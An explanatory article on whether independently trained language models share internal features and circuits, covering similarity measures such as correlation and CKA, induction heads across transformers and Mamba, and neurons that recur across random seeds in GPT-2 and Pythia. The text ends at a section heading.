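# Feature and Circuit Universality Across Independently Trained Language Models

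## What it means for two language models to share a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside such a network to work out how it arrives at its predictions. This takes a great deal of effort, and they usually study one model at a time. Universality is the possibility that separately trained models end up with the same internal features or circuits, so that work on one model would carry over to others.

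A team that finds the parts of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, that produce some behaviour must still work out what the finding implies about other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Trott takes a model instance to be one architecture with one set of starting weights and one training set, so a general claim about language models is a claim about a whole population of such instances. No one has a representative sample of that population, because companies and research groups built the existing models for their own reasons. Most of these models have no public counterpart that differs only in its seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the training data.

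Outsiders can use closed models such as Claude, Gemini and the recent GPT models only through a product or programming interface, so they cannot inspect their internals. They can inspect open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Whether they can infer something about Claude from a finding in Llama depends on how much the two models have in common internally, which can mean several things.

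### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector the model keeps at each token position. The vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer in turn takes its input from the vector and adds its output back in, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum.

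Each layer has attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head works independently of the others. Neurons sit in a separate block after the heads and process one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream along its own fixed direction. The activations of a head or neuron are the numbers it produces on a given input.

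A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of neurons). A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

A neuron often does not correspond to a single feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. This can work when most features are absent from most inputs, because features that share neurons are then seldom active at the same time.

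Bricken's team tried to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations **x** of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the strengths, so most of them are zero. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons, and many of these directions had much cleaner interpretations than the neurons did.

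A dictionary entry, or latent, is only a candidate for a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of the open-weight model Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random seeds, shared just 30% of their latents. Since SAEs trained on one model can differ this much, a mismatch between SAEs of two different models could come from the SAEs rather than the models.

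### The universality hypothesis

The idea of a shared mechanism predates modern language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starts. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, the team looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most closely with its own over a large set of images.

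Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The figure rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Small groups of neurons matched better than single ones. On average, a weighted sum of about five first-layer neurons in one network was enough to predict a neuron in the other fairly well. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks learn common subspaces, but that the axes spanning them differ from run to run. The evidence for this is strongest in the first two layers. In the deeper three, predictions were poor even when the weighted sum could include every neuron, and the team did not know why.

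Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, worded the hypothesis in the form most later work cites. They made three claims about neural networks, which they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental units, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They supported the third claim with evidence they called anecdotal, having found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image-recognition architectures.

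Olah and colleagues hoped that, if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of visual features and recognise its entries in each new network. If universality mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some lessons transfer between networks and others do not.

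They also saw a weakness in the existing evidence. Different features can correlate strongly, as detectors for fur texture and for a dog's body would over ordinary photographs. They argued that establishing universality would require characterising several features carefully, showing that those same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

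### Four levels of sameness

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four notions of universality. The table lists the paper's term for each beside a plainer name.

| Level | Original term | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | functional | the same outputs for the same inputs | identical next-token predictions |
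| Algorithm | algorithmic | the same computational steps | both sort a list by the same method |
| Representation | representational | the same information in their activations | both encode a token's position in the text |
| Component | implementation | individual parts with the same specialised job | both have a neuron that responds to French |

At every level, whether two models share a mechanism is usually a matter of degree. Anyone claiming that they do also has to say what differed between the models. It may be only the seed, or it may be the size, the training data, the architecture, or the post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant). Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed it was the smallest change possible, so that agreement between seeds would give a rough upper limit for agreement under larger changes. That limit was low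 at the component level, where 1 to 5% of neurons counted as universal. Two models from different companies will normally differ in all of these ways.

Two models that match at one level may differ at another. An experiment in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows clearly that models can behave alike but use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva built each procedure into a transformer by hand, then generated 100 variants of each transformer that kept its procedure. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so a test of behaviour alone would barely have distinguished them.

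The internal activations distinguished sorting procedures from counting procedures. Sun and Toneva scored each pair of procedures by testing whether variants of one resemble each other more than they resemble variants of the other. A score near 1 means the two sets of variants are indistinguishable. Pairs of sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01. Representations can therefore provide evidence about algorithms, at least when an experimenter compares whole sets of variants and already knows the right answer. A single pair of models provides much weaker evidence, because many circuits can implement the same algorithm and one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions.

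The term "the same component" also needs defining. Trott distinguishes five respects in which two attention heads might correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they form during training, their relations to other components, and their region of weight space. He examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. In nearly every run, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, so the similar timing does not show that they have the same function.

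### A worked example with two neurons

The gap between representation and component shows up in a case small enough to calculate by hand. It needs two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation between neuron i in one model and neuron j in another:

r = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢ σⱼ)

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two activations on the same input, μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over inputs. The value runs from −1 to 1.

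The second measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing whole layers. Put the activations of one model in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and those of the other model in Y, with the same inputs in the same order. Subtract from each column its mean. Then

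CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared covariation of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. An equivalent reading is that CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs, and comes out high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

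Suppose model A has two neurons with independent activations x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Model B also has two neurons, with activations (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each neuron in A has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each neuron in B, except that the correlation between y and (x − y)/√2 is −0.71. A search for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.9 would therefore find no neurons in common.

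Yet B holds exactly the same information as A, because its activations are A's activations rotated by 45 degrees and then flipped along one axis. CKA gives the pair a score of 1. Over n inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal n times the identity matrix, so each has Frobenius norm n√2 and the denominator is 2n². The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which has four entries of absolute value n/√2, so it is also 2n².

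The gap widens with more neurons. If each neuron of B mixes 64 neurons of A in equal proportions, the best correlation falls to 1/√64, or 0.125, while CKA stays at 1.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale but not every invertible linear map, as some earlier measures do. They proved that a measure ignoring all such maps cannot distinguish full-rank representations once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. They also tested whether each layer of one image network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another, using ten networks that differed only in their random initialization. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with between 1% and 15% for measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique that ignores most linear maps. The difference was much smaller on transformers, where all the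 measures did reasonably well.

How much a rotation matters depends on the part of the model. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and a failure to match them one by one is only weak evidence that two models differ. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so a rotation before that step generally changes the output. A failure to match neurons is therefore stronger evidence of a difference, though superposition can still spread the same feature across neurons differently in each model.

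CKA weights each direction by the variance it accounts for, so a rare feature with a small effect on the activations hardly changes the score. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicated or redundant features can change the score even when two models represent everything relevant to the task in the same way. Superposition also distorts it, according to *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026). With few inputs and many dimensions, CKA is biased towards its maximum, which *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites as one reason for caution about such scores. A CKA of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the number of inputs and a comparison with untrained or unrelated models.

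### Similar activations and similar effects

Correlation and CKA compare activations but don't measure whether the models use them. Suppose that two image models each have the fur and dog-body detectors described earlier, with identical activations on every ordinary photograph. One model uses the fur neuron to decide whether a picture shows a dog, and the other uses the body neuron. Since dogs in ordinary photographs have fur, the two models also give the same labels. They therefore have perfect correlational scores and agree perfectly in behaviour, even though they use different neurons to recognise dogs.

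Ablation can distinguish two models that both have a neuron for fur but use it differently. When an experimenter sets that neuron to zero in each model, the first stops recognising dogs, while the second still recognises them. This causal evidence bears on mechanism more directly than correlational evidence does, because a claim about mechanism is a claim about what produces the output.

Similarity scores can be high when performance is poor and low when performance is good. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that rotating a layer's activations can ruin a network's performance while the similarity score stays at 1, because the later layers still depend on the original axes. The same work found maps between networks that preserved performance well but had markedly lower CKA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment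 that altered the representations in several layers to reach preselected CKA values while barely affecting the network's function.

The two-neuron example also shows a difficulty with causal comparison. Suppose both models output x. In model A, zeroing the neuron y changes nothing. In model B, the output depends on both neurons, and zeroing the second changes the output from x to (x + y)/2. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore show different effects in two models that compute the same thing from the same information. An experimenter has to find the corresponding directions in the two models before intervening on them.

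*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) offers one way to test whether two models share a mechanism. The method learns a rotation for each model that gathers the behaviourally relevant information into a set of shared coordinates. It then runs the two models on different inputs, copies those coordinates from one into the other, rotates back, and lets the receiving model continue. Researchers call this kind of transplant an interchange intervention. If the coordinates encode a count of objects, for example, the receiving model should now act on the count from the other model's input. The test runs in both directions, and the score is how often the output is correct for the transplanted value.

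The two-way requirement responds to a criticism of model stitching, an older technique in which a trained map feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another. Grant argues that a stitched pair can perform well without the networks being similar, because the map can draw on information that the first network holds but never uses, and it need only produce a few activation patterns that happen to suffice. Other researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

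All of these interventions require access to the internals of at least one network, and most require access to both. Grant proposes an extra training objective for comparisons where the experimenter cannot intervene on one of the two, as is often the case with a brain. Neuroscientists can still record from a brain, but outsiders studying a closed language model can only change its input and observe its output, which gives direct evidence only at the level of behaviour.

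## Induction heads across transformers and other architectures

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Researchers have searched dozens of transformers for such heads and found them in all except ordinary one-layer models. This makes them the best-supported example of a component that recurs across models.

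### How the circuit works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate the behaviour with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which the name Dursley keeps recurring. Suppose a model has already read "Mrs Dursley" once and a later sentence has got as far as "Mrs D". If the model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", it should now predict "urs". Two heads in different layers achieve this:

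1. An earlier head, the previous-token head, copies information from each position to the one after it. The residual stream at the first "urs" now holds the information that the preceding token was "D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head looks for an earlier position whose preceding token was also "D". It finds the first "urs", attends to it, and raises the model's score for "urs" as the next token.

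This normally takes at least two layers. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends only on the residual stream at that position and at the current one. Without the previous-token head, the stream at "urs" would contain no information about the "D" before it. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that did not appear in training.

Researchers detect induction heads with sequences of random tokens, so that a head can't rely on which words usually go together. The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. In the version that Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use, the model reads a list of N tokens twice, and the score is

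P = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when the model is at position i. Position i − N + 1 comes just after the earlier copy of the current token. A head that always attends there scores 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

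The copying score measures a head's effect on the output. Olsson's team calculated how much a head directly raises each candidate token's logit, relative to the average, and what share of the total increase goes to the attended token. They rescaled this share to run from −1 to 1. A head must score well on both prefix matching and copying to count as an induction head. Many later studies check only the attention pattern. This can be misleading, because Olsson's team found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores.

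### Evidence from 34 transformers

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Anthropic transformers through training. Most had between one and six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. They varied size, architecture and, for some small models, the data, but did not test the effect of the random seed.

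They were mainly interested in in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short window in the first few billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

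Olsson's team proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They offered six arguments and rated each one. The table gives their ratings for this claim.

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
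| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal without neurons; medium, causal with them | not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | not rated | plausibility only |
| The weights explain how the heads work | weak, mechanistic, without neurons only | not rated |
| Measurements look alike from small to large models | not applicable | analogy only |

The architectural change lets each head blend the information it matches at a position with the same information from the previous position, so a single layer can do the work of the whole induction circuit. One-layer models with this change showed the same jump as deeper models, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

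The ablations are the best evidence, but they cover only the small models. In small models without neurons, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence is less clear for models with neurons, because attention and neurons can produce an effect jointly. *Reading Without a Reader* reports, for example, that in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the neuron block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

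For large models, the argument depends mainly on timing. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each model, and they pointed out that a common cause could explain the coincidence in timing. Models might first learn to combine heads across layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

Researchers outside Anthropic soon found induction heads in other models. In comments that Olsson's team published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had tested two-layer attention-only models by replacing the previous-token head's attention with attention to exactly the preceding token. This recovered 99% of the performance lost when the head is removed. A simple approximation of the induction head recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, so the simple rule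 doesn't capture everything the head does. Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

GPT-2, however, seems to have a second way of building an induction head. Olsson and colleagues describe evidence that one of its earlier heads finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. Anthropic's models could not do this because they do not store positions in the residual stream. Two heads can therefore behave identically on the standard test but belong to different circuits.

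### An induction circuit without attention

All these models are transformers, so their shared design could explain why they have the same circuit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Universality* by comparing a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba carries a state through the text and updates it at every token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the token with the few before it. Both models used the same training dataset and tokenizer, so they differed mainly in architecture.

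The team first compared features. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, and recorded the latents' activations on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia latent, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba latent. These correlations averaged 0.74 and exceeded 0.95 for more than 30% of Pythia latents.

Two controls help interpret the 0.74. Between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, the average was 0.81, so much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the SAEs. Between two Pythia models with different seeds, it was 0.76, so changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. For over 60% of latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia. The team found almost no similarity when they compared neurons instead. They also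 repeated the SAE comparison with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, and got similar but slightly lower figures.

The true effect of changing the architecture could be larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The highest correlation tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if the models are no more alike. Several Pythia latents could also share one counterpart.

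The circuit experiment, unlike these correlations, was causal. Wang and colleagues gave Mamba random sequences of the form A B … A and replaced selected activations with those from a run in which another token stood in B's place. If a replacement lowers the model's score for B, information about B must pass through that point. They traced the information backwards in three steps:

1. Replacing the layer-17 state just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 units, depending on the distance between the two As. In no other layer did the drop exceed 2.2.
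2. The information entered that state one position after B. Replacing the input there lowered the score by 9 to 17 units, while replacing it at A or B had almost no effect.
3. The convolution had brought the information there from both A and B. Corrupting either one before the convolution lowered the score by at least 8 units.

Mamba therefore stores A and B together and uses the second A to retrieve B. A transformer does the same with its two heads, so the models share an algorithm but no components. Mamba's convolution does the job of the previous-token head, much as the blending did in the altered one-layer transformers.

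A transformer stores the pair at B's position, while Mamba stores it one position later. Mamba's design would allow it to store the pair at B, and the team does not know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay in preliminary work on another task. Their evidence for a shared circuit comes from one small Mamba model, and they compared the two circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity.

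### What the heads do in larger models

A head that passes the standard induction test in a large model may do more than its counterpart in a small one. Olsson and colleagues described two heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test on random tokens but also had other functions. One helped with translation. As the model wrote a French or German version of an English sentence, the head attended to the English word that should come next. The other worked on lines such as "April frog: 0", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, even when they shared no words with the current line.

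Model size also affects how much induction heads matter. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads encode which task a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers find them by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, replacing one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measuring how far the model recovers the right answer.

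Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function-vector heads separately and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. The two kinds overlap somewhat, so when they removed induction heads they spared the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

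The result seems to contradict Olsson's team, but much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson's team measured it as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Learning a task from examples is a different ability from predicting later tokens better, and the two depend on different heads.

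A head's function can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They conclude that the findings are evidence against strong versions of universality, because the relative importance of the two types of head changes with model size.

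Larger models still depend on induction heads for tasks that consist of continuing a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

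Induction behaviour varies more across current model families. Bajaj and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a list of 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at the list's midpoint. Induction heads should make a model favour the word that came after the repeated word in the list. The chat versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma did favour that word, but both versions of Llama barely did. The table shows the probability each chat model assigned to that word with one induction head removed and with 100 removed.

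| Chat model | 1 head removed | 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0430 | 0.0142 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0042 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0035 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

Removing random heads usually raised the probability, so general damage does not explain the falls. But 100 heads is a large group, and the score may not identify specialised heads well, since most heads in each model had similar scores. In the base version of Llama, for example, scores averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Post-training also made a difference in Mistral, where the base version tended to repeat the current word and only the chat version favoured the word that had followed it earlier.

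*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found much smaller groups of heads in three open models from two developers: three heads in Pythia 1B, three in OLMo 1B and four in OLMoE, which activates only part of its network for each token. Removing the group cut accuracy on random repeated sequences from 4.05% to 0.25% in Pythia, from 1.00% to 0.05% in OLMo and from 4.80% to zero in OLMoE. Two highly selective heads accounted for nearly all of OLMo's ability on this task, while in Pythia the ability was spread over about six less selective heads, some of which also had other functions.

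Xu also removed the previous-token heads, and induction accuracy fell to 0.3% or less in all three models, as the two-step account predicts. These figures need some caution because the models were rarely right even before any heads were removed, and in OLMoE removing random heads from the same layers also cut accuracy, to 1.30%. Xu lists identical control figures for both experiments, although the two sets of heads differ in number and in the layers they occupy, so the previous-token result may lack a properly matched control.

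The way developers build a model affects how much it relies on induction heads, even when the training data is the same. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with 3 billion parameters. The second started with fewer layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones, and the third ran some of its layers twice on each input. The second and third models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one, both for learning from examples and for predicting later tokens. In the second model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that already performed induction before the duplication.

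### Whether induction heads are a typical case

Induction heads are likely to recur more reliably than other circuits. Nearly all text contains repetition, and exploiting it lowers the loss enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training curve. The circuit is also about the simplest one that needs two attention heads to work together. A rarer or more complicated skill would receive a weaker training signal and could be implemented in more ways.

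Wang's team found a similar pattern in features. They had GPT-4o rate the complexity of Pythia's latents from the text that activated them most. The simplest latents, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, tended to have near-perfect counterparts in Mamba. For more complex latents, the correlation with the closest match was usually between 0.3 and 0.8, and they also matched less well between seeds. The correlation measure may account for part of this decline, because two latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples of it. Even so, an average over all latents makes the models' more abstract features look more alike than the evidence warrants.

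Circuits for tasks with several steps appear to vary more. Xu reports that in a companion study of the same three models, different model families used different attention patterns for the same task. One of the tasks was choosing the right name to complete a sentence, which GPT-2 does with a larger circuit that includes induction heads.

Induction heads are therefore better treated as close to an upper limit on universality than as a typical case. Finding one in Llama is good reason to expect that a closed transformer also contains a head that passes the same test. But it doesn't show which layer that head is in, how many heads perform induction, or how much the closed model relies on them when it learns a task from examples.

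## Neurons and attention heads in models that differ only by random seed

Induction heads recur in nearly all transformers, but they are an unusually favourable case for universality. To measure how common such recurrence is, researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds and count how many neurons and heads reappear. This is the least demanding test of universality because the runs share an architecture, training method and training text. A component that appears in one run but not the next is unlikely to appear in a model from another company.

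A component that recurs in every seed may still depend on something all the runs share, such as their training text, and so may not appear in models trained differently.

### Fifty runs of one model family

Much of the evidence comes from the Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the five that already existed, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed sets the starting weights and how the training software shuffles documents and packs them into sequences, so each run trains on the same text divided differently.

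The runs are alike by most overall measures. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks follows nearly the same course during training in every seed of a given model size. The team also trained simple classifiers to read seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech and sentiment, from the models' activations. At every size, these properties became much easier to read between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

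Models that differ only by seed agree less well on individual answers. The team compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this means two models pick the same answer about five times in eight. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, because models this small get many of the questions wrong.

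Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. To find when these runs became abnormal, van der Wal's team fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states according to properties of the weights, such as their size and variance. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, well before their benchmark accuracy dropped. They never made the usual next transition, and they fell back to earlier states as their accuracy declined.

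Both outliers were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, so a researcher with only one of those runs would have had a one in five chance of studying an unusual model. Ten runs are too few to show whether such failures become more common as models grow.

### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur across five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of varied text and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron in the first model of each size, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in any layer of each of the other four models.

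With tens of thousands of candidates, even an unrelated neuron will have a fairly good best match, so the team needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, and searched again among the resulting mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the four other models m:

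ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ [maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxⱼ r̄(i, j)]

Here r(i, j) is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and r̄(i, j) is the correlation with mixture j. The mixtures contain the same information as the layer but remove anything special about its individual neurons. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it matches some particular neuron much better than a random mixture.

Gurnee's team called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, which the paper's summary gives as 1.23% (the division gives 1.27%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Even if larger models tend to have fewer universal neurons, size can't fully explain these differences, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but has a lower share. The team left the cause of the differences open.

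A neuron with a good match in one model usually had one in every model. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) show in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* how much the percentage of neurons that count as universal depends on it. They examined five seeds of GPT-2 small a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training. The table gives the percentages.

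| Training steps | Cut-off of 0.4 | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16%, because Nandan's team scored each pair of models separately and used only 5 million tokens. But even at the most lenient cut-off, almost nine in ten neurons had no counterpart. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

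### What the recurring neurons do

Universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for one specific thing. The inputs to other neurons usually follow roughly a bell curve. Gurnee's team inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. Most of those they could classify belonged to a few families.

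| Family | What activates the neuron | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or piece of a word | first two layers |
| Alphabet | a single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | a subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous-token | a property of the token before, such as containing a comma | layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | how far into the text the current token is | layers 0 to 2 |
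| Syntax | negation, plurals or verb forms | throughout |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | no single location given |

The team found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Several families contained near-duplicates within one model, including 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text marker.

These families describe what activates a neuron, but Gurnee's team also used the weights to study how neurons affect the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became steadily more common until the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. This pattern held in all five seeds and in five Pythia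 models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models can therefore have similar numbers of each kind of neuron at each depth even though most of their individual neurons have no counterpart in the other models.

Two rarer roles affect the output less directly. An entropy neuron changes how confident the model is by writing strongly to the residual stream in a direction that barely affects any token's score. Just before computing the scores, the model rescales the whole stream to a standard spread, so this large addition shrinks everything else and makes the probabilities more even. Attention-deactivation neurons switch heads off by making them attend to the first token of the text, from which a typical head in GPT-2 medium copies very little. The evidence that these two roles are universal is thinner because the team tested them by intervening on single seeds, although they found entropy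 neurons in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter more than others by setting each group to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing all the others changed them very little. The first result fits Gurnee's observation that universal neurons have unusually large weights, which training penalises unless they are useful. The second result needs replication because it would mean that about 94% of the neurons are nearly dispensable.

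### When heads form and where they sit

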